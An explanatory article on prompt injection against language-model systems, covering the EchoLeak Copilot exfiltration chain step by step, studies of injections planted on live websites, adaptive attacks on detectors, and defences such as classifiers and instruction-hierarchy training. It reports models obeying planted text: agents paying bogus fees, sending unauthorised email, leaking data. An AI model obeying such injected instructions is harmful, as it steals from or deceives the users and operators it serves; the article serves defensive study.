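# How deployed language-model systems guard against prompt injection and keep user uploads out of data pipelines

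## What is prompt injection, and has it been seen outside the laboratory?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what should follow the text it has received. An attacker writes instructions into something the model will read, and the model follows them even though neither the system's operator nor its user gave them. The term dates from 2022. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks common software weaknesses, lists prompt injection as the first risk for applications that use language models. Depending on the application, a successful attack may slant a summary or expose the contents of someone's mailbox.

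The attack became a practical worry once companies connected models to material that strangers write, such as web pages, incoming email and uploaded documents. Some of that material stays in the system after the conversation ends, so an instruction inside it can take effect weeks later, when a different person is using the system.

### One input, several authors

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C describes a model used in recruitment. The developer has given it a standing instruction to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements, and the software supplies each candidate's CV. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the application for interview. A recruiter who opens the file can't see this text, but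 the model receives it with the rest of the CV and may act on it.

This can happen because of how the application assembles the model's input. The application starts with the developer's instructions, which cover the task, the scoring criteria and the form of the answer. It then adds the recruiter's request, perhaps to rank five applicants, and the text extracted from the CVs. It may also include earlier turns of the conversation and passages from a document store. The result is one long text, which the software splits into tokens (the word fragments a model works with) and the model then continues. Developers can label the parts, but the model has no enforced boundary between instructions and data. David C's definition of prompt injection emphasizes that developers then treat the reply as though such a boundary existed. In the recruiter's case, the manipulated score appears in the same column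 as the genuine scores and looks just like them.

Prompt injection can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it can act through tools, for instance by sending email or editing files. The model writes a structured request, called a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out. If the recruiter's assistant can book interviews, the hidden text might produce a calendar invitation as well as a high score. David C advises developers to assume the worst case, that whoever controls the text has direct access to the tools.

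Developers usually respond to prompt injection by adding guardrails, which are checks or transformations placed before, around or after a model to block or weaken harmful inputs and outputs. Examples would be a scanner that looks for invisible text in CVs, or a filter that strips web links from the model's replies.

In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions as their own message to the system. For example, a job candidate might tell a company's application bot to pass them through the screening. In an indirect injection, the instructions are inside content that the model has to process, such as a file, an image, an email or a web page. The CV with the hidden line is an indirect injection whoever uploads it, although some papers classify all injections in uploaded documents as "direct".

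In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. A recruiter who coaxes the assistant into writing something its developer has forbidden is the attacker, whereas the recruiter is the victim when a CV steers the assistant. The two categories overlap when the attacker types directly into the chat, and Google, in an April 2026 report on injections in web pages, describes direct injection simply as a user jailbreaking a chatbot. Whether the user is the attacker still matters a good deal when designing a defence.

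An uploaded CV can involve up to three people: the candidate who wrote it, the person who uploaded it, and the recruiter who uses the system. The uploader may be the candidate, an agency, or the recruiter. A login identifies who uploaded the file but not who wrote it. The recruiter has the authority to instruct the assistant, but that authority covers what the recruiter types, not the text of a CV the recruiter attaches. The CV is therefore untrusted content, meaning input whose author has no authority to give the system instructions, even when it arrives from a trusted employee's account.

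### The two routes of an upload

An upload can reach a model straight away. When the recruiter attaches the CV, the software extracts its text and adds it to the model's input with the recruiter's question. If the hidden line has an effect, it occurs in that conversation, where the recruiter at least knows which file is involved.

Injected instructions can also reach a model through stored files. Many systems pass uploaded files to an ingestion pipeline, software that parses documents, splits them into passages and indexes them. Months later, another recruiter asks which past applicants have worked in logistics. The system searches its index and places the passages that seem to match in the model's input, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. One of those passages may contain the hidden line. The second recruiter did not upload the file and may not know that it exists. An assistant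 that keeps notes about its users between conversations can similarly carry an injected instruction forward. If the operator later trains a model on its stored files, planted text can affect the model itself, which is one form of data poisoning.

Storing uploads can also put honest uploaders at risk. A CV contains a home address and an employment history, and an index that serves the whole company can expose both to people who were never meant to read them. An operator therefore has to guard against harmful files and also protect the private information in harmless ones.

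### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows the storage route at work in a widely used product. Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's own material. For each question it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history, and gives the model whatever seems relevant. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through this machinery by sending an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it carries the official identifier CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, set out the researchers' own account of the attack. In outline:

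1. An attacker emails an employee. The message contains instructions, but their wording suits a human recipient and never mentions AI. Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts lets the message through.
2. The message waits in the mailbox. The employee does not have to click anything in it.
3. Later the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. The search picks out the attacker's message together with internal documents, and all of it lands in the same model input.
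4. The model follows the message. It selects sensitive material from its input and writes that material into a web address in its answer. A filter that should remove outside links misses this one because of its format.
5. The employee's software tries to load the address automatically, as it would load a picture. A browser policy should refuse unknown sites, but the request passes through a Microsoft service on the approved list, and the data reaches the attacker's server.

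Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim only has to use the product as usual. The attacker could reach anything in the model's input: the chat history, documents that Copilot had fetched, and details the system loads in advance, such as user and organisation names. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the vulnerability record at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

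Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to install anything. The flaw became public on 11 June, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025). SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that Microsoft said nobody had used the flaw in the wild, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

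The accounts differ more on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. *EchoLeak*, a short question-and-answer page also from Aim Security, mentions that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. If that setting worked as described, it would have blocked the attack's route, but Copilot would also have ignored mail from clients and suppliers.

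Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the point at which prompt injection stopped being largely theoretical. Willison (2025), a software developer writing on his blog about the disclosure, calls it an extended variant of data thefts that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products, where the model also sent private data out in a link. He traces them all to systems that can reach private data, read text from an attacker, and have some channel to the outside. Aim Labs' real addition was an attack that required no click. The term "real-world" in Reddy and Gujral's subtitle describes the product better than the attackers, because the only people known to have carried out EchoLeak are the ones who reported it.

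### Injections on live websites

Most evidence that people other than researchers plant injections comes from the public web, which anyone can search. Two large studies drew on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google's threat-intelligence staff searched several monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) covers about half of the October 2025 snapshot, some 1.2 billion addresses.

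Both teams started by searching for telltale phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Both found that most pages containing these phrases were tutorials, research papers and security blogs about prompt injection. Google used its Gemini model to assess whether the suspicious text belonged to the page's subject or looked out of place, and people then reviewed what remained. Khodayari and colleagues reviewed all their matches through a mix of automatic grouping and manual inspection. They confirmed 12,075 injections among 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. These injections were on 9,676 pages from 285 hosts (a host is roughly one website), or about eight pages in every million. They added about 3,300 from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet, for a total of 15,387. The additions help describe what injections look like, but they can't be used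 to estimate how common injections are, because the team found them by searching for the telltale phrases.

Most of the planted texts Google found were pranks that change an assistant's tone of voice, requests that AI summaries include some useful context, attempts to have a business recommended above its rivals, or notices meant to keep AI agents away. One of these notices leads the agent to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to extract data or delete files, and judged most of them to be experiments or pranks.

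Khodayari and colleagues counted the injections by aim, and a single text could have more than one. The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt a model's output, nearly always by making the model produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyright, and 3,096 were meant to expose automated visitors, for example by telling any AI that fills in a form to include a word that identifies it as an AI. Only 13 were meant to obtain data, and 48 promoted a job candidate to screening software.

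Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the texts. Around 87% of the texts were invisible to a human visitor. Many of these were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers do not display.

In the Common Crawl sample, website operators had planted about 81% of the injections on their own sites. People who contributed material to someone else's platform, such as a job advertisement, had planted another 18%, and commenters and forum users had planted the rest. The typical injection on the web, at least of the kind that a phrase list can find, therefore comes from a site owner who wants to keep AI scrapers away, not from a thief. It is still an injection, since neither the scraper's operator nor its user gave the instruction.

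Some prompt injections found outside the laboratory are attempts at theft or sabotage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* summarises ten planted texts described by the security company Forcepoint, which published its findings in the same week of April 2026 as Google. Some were mild, such as one that claimed credit for a page's content on behalf of a consultant looking for work. Others were meant to make an agent delete a developer's files, reveal a secret access key, or send a $5,000 payment through PayPal, with the exact steps supplied. Mayur Sewani, the Forcepoint researcher, takes that precision as a sign that the author meant the text for immediate use rather than as a test. That seems a fair inference about intent, but ten examples cannot show how common such attacks are. Sewani also notes that the danger grows with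 the agent's privileges; a browser assistant that can only summarise cannot send a payment.

Google repeated its scan on successive snapshots and found a relative increase of 32% in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Khodayari and colleagues point out that Google published no figure for overall prevalence, so the base of that percentage is unknown, and Google itself describes the category as small. Their own data are better evidence that injections persist than that they are increasing. They looked up older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive and found that, among pages with a copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection at that time.

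All of these counts are lower bounds, and they miss the places that matter most for uploads, such as a recruiter's inbox of CVs, which web crawlers can't see. Common Crawl also omits most social media and anything behind a login. A hostile site can show its injection only to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else. Phrase lists catch familiar English wording but can miss disguised and changing injections. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes such injections in the company's own traffic data.

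### Planted is not the same as successful

A web crawl can count the instructions people have planted in pages, but it doesn't show whether any AI system has read or followed them. For an instruction to work, an AI system has to visit the page, the software has to pass the relevant part to the model, and the model has to follow the instruction. For most of the harmful aims, the system also needs a tool that can carry it out.

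Khodayari and colleagues tested how often models follow injected instructions. They drew 100 distinct injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%.

Models complied with the injected instructions in 3.9% of runs when the software had stripped the page down to plain text (8% for small models), but in only 0.2% when they received the raw server response. The researchers attribute the difference to signs in the raw version that a passage was hidden. Stripping the page removes those signs, so the passage looks like ordinary text. Part of the drop, however, came from the roughly one quarter of raw-page runs that ended in an error because the page was too long for the model's input. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and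 complied with it anyway.

Each test was a single summary, without tools or the protections of a commercial product, and the researchers caution that complete agents could be more or less susceptible. The planted texts were also mostly crude, so the low rate applies to the injections people currently post on the web. An attack tuned to one product, like the one the EchoLeak researchers developed, may succeed far more often.

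Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, seemed to supply the missing proof. It describes two live fraud campaigns that the security company had come across, but does not estimate how common such campaigns are. In one, a site posed as the documentation of a programming library. Its operators had manipulated search results so that an agent looking for help would find it, and text invisible to human visitors presented a $3 licence fee as the ordinary way to fix an error. In the other, a site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text claiming that it was the real DeBank site.

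Zscaler then built its own agent, with a web browser and a payment tool, and tested it with 26 models in a closed environment with no real money. It set no spending limit, to measure the greatest possible exposure. On the fake library site, four models made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the fake DeBank site, the agent only had to identify which addresses it trusted. No model accepted the fake site when the genuine one was there for comparison. When the genuine address was absent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site if it appeared among other web sources, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given the fake page alone.

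These results do not establish the "measurable real-world impact" that Zscaler claims for them. The websites were real and presumably meant to defraud, but the only agent known to have paid was Zscaler's own, using pretend money. Zscaler checked the cryptocurrency wallet named on the library site and found payments larger than the site's price, which it says may have come from earlier scams. The site also offered the same bogus licence to human developers, so even a payment of the right amount would not have been evidence that an agent had paid.

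The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, cites Zscaler for the claim that the campaigns caused agents to make unauthorised payments, resulting in financial losses. Zscaler's report records no such loss. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and says it does not represent the organisation's official views, but anyone who counts incidents from the database will include this one. To show that a planted instruction had worked, an investigator would need evidence from the victim's side, such as a deployed agent's log showing that it read the page and then sent the money.

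## Why is prompt injection hard to stop?

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an almost thirty-year-old attack on databases in which a program also ends up running someone's data as a command. SQL injection has a reliable fix, but David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because the fix relies on databases keeping commands separate from data, which language models don't do. Prompt injection is also hard to stop because people sometimes want an assistant to follow the instructions in a document, and better engineering of the model would not remove that difficulty.

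### A separate place for data

SQL is the language programs use to query a database. Suppose the recruiter's software looks up applicants by name, and a careless developer has it paste each name into the query between single quotation marks. An applicant called O'Brien will break the query by accident, because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and tries to read "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker can deliberately enter a name with an apostrophe and put their own command after it.

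The fix is a parameterised query. The developer writes the command with a placeholder, here a question mark, and the software sends the name separately. The database determines the command's structure without reading the name, so nothing in the name can change what the command does.

| | Database query | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer writes | `SELECT score FROM applicants WHERE name = ?` | Score this CV against the job requirements. |
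| An outsider supplies | `O'Brien` | The text of a CV, including a hidden line that asks for approval |
| The software passes on | A command and, separately, a value | One sequence of tokens |
| The outsider's text can affect | Which rows match | Any part of the reply |

A prompt has no equivalent of the question mark that holds a place for data in a parameterized SQL query. According to David C, a language model contains neither "data" nor "instructions" and only predicts the next token from everything before it. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that a word such as "write" has the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or from an outsider. A mechanism called attention then combines information from different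 positions in the text, so the developer's sentence and the outsider's both affect the prediction of the next word.

Developers can still give the model clues about who wrote what. They put labels around the CV, and some reserve special markers that outsiders can't type. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary. Software can stop a candidate from forging a marker, but whether the model treats the marked text as data depends on how it was trained. A database, by contrast, can keep a name out of a command without any training.

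SQL injection took a long time to subside, even though parameterised queries were available as a complete fix. David C dates its peak to around 2010, more than a decade after it was first described, and credits its later decline to better defaults that followed years of breaches. He worries that companies are now building language models into most applications in the same way, but without an equivalent fix.

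### The confused deputy

David C would rather compare prompt injection to the confused deputy problem, in which a program has more privileges than its user and the user can induce it to misuse them. For example, a company's print service might be able to open every file. If an employee without access to the payroll file asks the service to print it, the service does so because it checks only its own permissions. The developer can fix this by making the service check the employee's permissions.

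The recruiter's assistant is also a deputy, because it can book interviews and the candidate can't. But the print-service fix doesn't transfer easily, because the assistant's whole input contributes to each tool call, and nothing in the call records whose text prompted it. The software can check whether the recruiter may book interviews, but that check passes even when the candidate's text prompted the call.

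For this reason David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". A developer can repair a classical confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model some risk, known as residual risk, will remain after every precaution. He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, to distrust products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and to consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. His judgment as an experienced engineer, which he doesn't present as proof, is that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way they have mitigated SQL injection.

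### When the user wants the content obeyed

Prompt injection would be hard to stop even if a model could perfectly distinguish its user's words from everything else, because users sometimes ask it to follow instructions in data. If a user types "do what this email asks", an assistant that never follows such instructions would have to refuse. To do the task, it has to work out which of the email's instructions came from an attacker and follow only the others.

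Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured how much this matters. They built on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated errands with tools while some of the material it reads contains an injection. They sorted the errands by how much the user had spelled out:

- In a fully specified task, the user gives the action and all its details, as in a request to change an address to a particular street and city.
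- In a "param-open" task, the user names the action but leaves details to the content. A request to pay the bill in a certain file is an example, because the amount and the payee are in the file.
- In an "action-open" task, the user leaves even the action to the content, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address.

AgentDojo includes a static attack, a fixed set of injections written without regard to the defence being tested. Ma and colleagues added an adaptive attack, which revises each injection to get past the system being tested. The attack has no information about which defence is running, only whether each attempt succeeded. A second language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses the results so far to generate a possible explanation for why some attempts worked better than others, then writes a new version. It has six rounds to do this. The original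 June 2026 experiments covered banking, workplace chat and travel, with 389 attack cases, five models and nine defences. A later revision expanded the benchmark to six task suites and ten defences.

PIGuard is a classifier that scores each sentence of incoming content and deletes those it flags as injections. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the static attack succeeded in 58.6% of cases without a defence and in none with PIGuard. The adaptive attack succeeded against PIGuard in 28% of cases overall, with rates of 64% on action-open tasks and 24% on the others. The later revision of the paper puts the action-open figure at 54.2%, from only 24 cases. The existing adaptive attacks that Ma and colleagues started from got past PIGuard in at most 11.3% of cases, so most of the gain came from their revisions to those attacks. Their explanation is that PIGuard detects text that looks like an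 instruction, and on an open-ended task an injection doesn't have to. For example, it can be an extra item on a to-do list, which looks like the other items.

The 64% figure needs some caution because it comes from only 42 cases, 27 in banking and none in travel. The injected goals in banking usually required a single call to a tool the agent was already using, while those in travel required a chain of unrelated steps, so banking was easier to attack for reasons other than the user's wording. Two of the suites added in the revision, which simulate GitHub and shopping, fit the pattern. In both, attack success reached 77.8% on action-open tasks and never exceeded 25.4% on fully specified ones. A third added suite, about daily life, doesn't fit it, because the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent carried out the attacker's goal in more than 66% of cases for every type of task.

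The choice of model also made a large difference. In the June experiments with no defence, none of the attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in the action-open cases, while 28.6% of those on GPT-5.4-mini did. An attacker with more than six rounds might succeed more often. Still, leaving the action open seems to raise the risk without making a successful attack inevitable.

Two defences in the study, Progent and DRIFT, restrict the agent to a plan derived from the user's request. With GPT-4o-mini, they held the adaptive attack's success rate to 7.7% and 6.4%, and they did not show the large gap on action-open tasks. A request to read a to-do list often authorises only reading, so these defences block a payment however the attacker words it. But they can also block a payment the user put on the list. DRIFT reduced the share of harmless tasks the GPT-4o-mini agent completed from 66.7% to 49.1%.

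Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that the problem often isn't about instructions. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. Whether the assistant should process the refund depends on whether that is true, which it can't tell from the wording.

Researchers created 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply or was neutral. They tested whether Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two injection classifiers from Meta, could tell the versions apart. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. To some extent the design guaranteed these low scores, because the emails avoided the stock phrases that such classifiers learn to detect, and the classifiers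 never saw the user's request. But an operator who screens email without the user's request has the same limitation.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also had one model write and revise emails to attack an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked only for summaries. The revised emails led the assistant to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for the originals. Most often, the attacking model had invented an earlier message from the user. However, the assistant's standing instructions told it to send emails directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first, which ruled out the simplest way to check whether the message was real.

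Clearer instructions from the user can help a lot. In another of their experiments, which involved no attacker, a colleague's message asked for a task the user had authorised and an outside email the user hadn't approved. Across 100 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the email in 6, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user had stated that external communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

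### Could a model learn the boundary?

As David C says, current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, but next-token prediction doesn't rule out learning one. A model might learn that a CV containing a planted command is most likely to be followed by an ordinary assessment of the CV. Models already behave this way much of the time. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, they followed the injections collected from the web in 1.6% of runs.

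Researchers have also tried to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model itself. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed how a model represents data. The surrounding software marks each token as instruction or data. For each data token, the model takes the usual embedding, splits its numbers into pairs and rotates every pair by 90 degrees. The word "write" in a CV therefore has a different embedding from "write" in the developer's instructions, and nothing a candidate types can undo the rotation. The researchers then trained the altered models on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, with no attacks among them.

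The experiments covered six models with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, small by current standards. One test measured how well the models separated instructions from data by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input, and checking whether the model carried it out only in the first case. Scores on this test were between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points higher than for ordinary versions of the same models. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections and from 45% to 36% on a harder set, though one of the six models did worse on the harder set.

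Zverev and colleagues also found that, in an altered model, a simple classifier could tell data tokens from instruction tokens with 100% accuracy from the first layer. When they gave the injected words the embeddings of instructions instead, the model carried out the injection almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation itself was helping. But the model still followed some injections in text that it clearly represented as data, which shows that information about where a sentence came from can influence a model's behaviour without controlling it.

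The attacks in these tests came from existing benchmarks, and nobody adapted them to the altered models. Each test was also a single exchange, with the data identified to the software in advance. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of injections in CV screening, considers separation by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) the strongest evidence that keeping instructions and data in separate channels works, but notes that this method requires the ability to train the model. A company that rents access to someone else's model usually can't train it.

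### What the impossibility proofs assume

Several researchers have tried to state the pessimistic view mathematically. Pant and colleagues start from the security property that decisions such as refusing a request or authorising a tool call may depend on the meaning of untrusted text, but not on its encoding. A request should lead to the same decision whether it is written in plain English or in a cipher. They argue that a model which processes trusted and untrusted text together can't guarantee this.

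Their argument has three steps. First, they consider an observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of representation have the same distribution to 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, for example, even the best observer is wrong 5% of the time. Instructions and data share a vocabulary, so their embeddings overlap and the error can't be zero. Second, attention lets untrusted text into the computation that produces the decisions. Third, training covers a finite number of examples while the possible encodings of a message are endless, so training can't certify that all of them will lead to the same decision.

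Pant and colleagues prove the first step, the overlap, only for embeddings. They assume it for the deeper layers, where the model has taken context into account. Zverev and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption. They found that even in unaltered models, a simple classifier could reliably separate instructions from data after several layers, at least on their test prompts. The argument also concludes only that the property can't be guaranteed, so a particular model might have it without anyone being able to certify it. Even then, the property wouldn't cover every injection, because a false claim of approval in plain English changes the meaning of an email. A model could therefore satisfy the definition and still act on the claim.

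The theorem by Pant and colleagues does not cover models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, models that structurally block untrusted text from influencing decisions, or systems in which software outside the model authorises tool calls. It is therefore not an argument against enforcing a boundary in any of these ways.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a narrower kind of defence, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. They give every prompt a harm score and call it safe if the score is below some threshold. They prove that no wrapper can at once give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and produce only safe prompts. If the scores in a series of safe prompts approach the threshold, the wrapper leaves each of those prompts unchanged. Because it treats similar prompts similarly, it must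 also leave unchanged the prompt on which the series converges, which is not safe because its score is at the threshold.

This proof requires a space of prompts without gaps, whereas real prompts are strings of separate tokens. Bhatt and colleagues also prove that, for finite sets of prompts, a wrapper that makes everything safe must turn some different prompts into the same one, losing information. They checked their proofs by computer, which confirms the logic but not that the assumptions describe real defences. The theorem does not cover a filter that rejects a suspicious CV, or PIGuard, because it either deletes a sentence or keeps it. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude retraining, changes to the model's architecture, checks on its output and human review.

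The proof by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian is the simplest of the three and the hardest to engineer around, because it makes no assumptions about how the model works. In the example of the travel refund email, either the head of department approved the refund or an attacker invented the approval, but everything the assistant can see or check is identical in both cases. It must therefore pay with the same probability, p, in each case. Its chance of paying the attacker is p, and its chance of refusing the genuine claim is 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

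The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies only where two such indistinguishable cases exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it doesn't prove that they exist in every deployment. It would apply equally to a human clerk who had only the email to go on. But a clerk would probably ring the head of department, and the theorem doesn't apply to a clerk or an assistant that can check the approval with a trusted source.

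## How do text guardrails work, and how well do they hold?

A company that rents a language model can still add guardrails around it, such as screening a CV before the model reads it, labelling the CV as data, or checking the reply before anyone sees it. Model developers can also train a model to ignore instructions that appear in the wrong place, like the text of a CV. These guardrails work best against the kinds of injection their designers anticipated. Most have done badly against attackers who could keep revising an injection until it worked.

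### Screening text before the model reads it

The simplest screen is a list of patterns. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, uses one as a baseline. Its patterns cover four kinds of text: phrases that override earlier instructions, attempts to extract the system's standing instructions, invitations to play a role, and signs of encoded text. The software blocks any input that matches at least one pattern. An operator can see exactly why the list blocked a file. But an attacker can reword an injection to avoid the patterns, and legitimate text can contain the same phrases, as Khodayari and colleagues found when they searched the web.

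A fine-tuned classifier learns its own patterns from examples. Its developers take a small language model already trained on general text and train it further on texts labelled as harmless or as injections. The classifier then gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the software blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three well-known detectors built this way: Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard, and a detector from the security company Protect AI. Google's Model Armor does the same job, but it is proprietary.

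A classifier can catch wordings that aren't on a list, as long as they resemble its training examples. It normally isn't given the user's request, and neither were the classifiers that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested.

Published scores can make classifiers look better than they are. The usual measure is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real. Shire and Kim found that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data still flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts from public collections. To make the test difficult, they chose prompts about subjects such as security and the design of AI instructions. An operator should not expect the same rate for ordinary CVs, although a CV from someone who tests AI systems for a living might resemble these prompts.

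Adjusting the threshold didn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim trained each of three detector designs five times and tried thresholds across the whole range. No detector reached an F1 of 0.95 while flagging 10% or less of the difficult prompts. They then added difficult harmless examples to the training data of the two neural detectors. This nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts the researchers had written but left many on prompts from public collections, which suggests that the detectors had learned the style of the added examples.

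Performance also varied with the subject of the text. One detector caught only 43.5% of attacks in text about programming, but nearly all attacks in other subjects. Another, based on word frequencies, flagged about a quarter of harmless legal texts. Operators therefore need to test a detector on the kinds of documents they handle.

A flawed test can make a detector look better than it is. In an early version of the test set for *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the attacks were isolated sentences of about 20 words and the harmless examples were documents of about 120 words, so a classifier could get nearly everything right by learning that short texts were attacks. The researchers fixed this by placing the injections in the middle of documents. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research that found such shortcuts are common, and that detectors score several points lower on a standard accuracy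 measure when the test comes from a collection they weren't trained on. The same research found that several detectors in commercial use fail on indirect attacks, the kind that matters for uploads.

### When attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if few uploads are malicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company receives 1,000,000 uploads and 100 of them contain an injection. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious uploads and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

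| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

so more than 99 of every 100 alarms concern harmless files. If the company blocks every flagged file, it turns away 9,999 honest uploads. If people check the alarms instead, at two minutes each, they will need about 336 hours, and five injections will still get through.

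The same detector would look excellent on a typical benchmark. Attacks make up 53% of the main test set in *PIDS-Bench*, so 99% of the detector's alarms on it would be real.

A false-positive rate of 1% is realistic for some products. *SelfGrader* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, reports that Meta's Prompt Guard wrongly flagged an average of 0.93% of harmless prompts across four collections, and 2.5% in the hardest one. These were chatbot prompts, so the rate for uploaded documents may differ.

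Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector in the invented example would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than 9% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless uploads. The proportion of malicious uploads matters just as much. If 1% of uploads contained an injection, about half of the original detector's alarms would be real.

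An alarm is still useful, because a flagged file in the example is about 94 times as likely to be malicious as a file picked at random. That could justify a minor precaution, such as letting the assistant summarise the file but not send email while reading it, even where it wouldn't justify rejecting the file.

### Marking text and training the model

Other guardrails leave the injection in the input and try to help the model ignore it. One of these, spotlighting, changes how outside text looks. The software might put markers around a CV, insert a special character throughout it, or encode it, and the standing instructions explain that text in this form is data. In the version Nasr and colleagues describe, the markers go around the trusted text instead, and the model is told to pay extra attention to it.

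Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. The recruiter's request to rank the applicants would appear both before and after the CVs, so that the model reads a genuine instruction last. Both methods are inexpensive and work with a rented model. However, they depend on the model to act on the markers or the reminder, and an injection can get around them if it is worded as a necessary step in the user's task.

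Training can make a model less dependent on reminders. In an instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues formalised in 2024, the developer's instructions have priority over the user's, and both have priority over text from outside sources. Training teaches this order through examples in which instructions conflict and the correct answer follows the higher-priority one.

StruQ and Meta SecAlign apply a similar idea to injections. StruQ reserves special markers to separate instructions from data, then trains the model on examples in which the data contains an injection and the correct answer ignores it. Meta SecAlign uses preference training. Each example pairs an answer that does the user's task with one that obeys the injection, and training makes the first more likely.

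StruQ and Meta SecAlign, unlike ASIDE, need attacks among their training examples, so they may teach the model to resist only familiar injections. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that adding more attacks doesn't necessarily help. They trained a small model on injections written by another model that adapted to it. Most of the successful injections used one of two templates. After training, the small model resisted those templates better, but the success rate of a family of attacks it hadn't trained on rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

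### Hidden tests and second runs

DataSentinel and MELON look for an injection's effect on a model instead of its wording.

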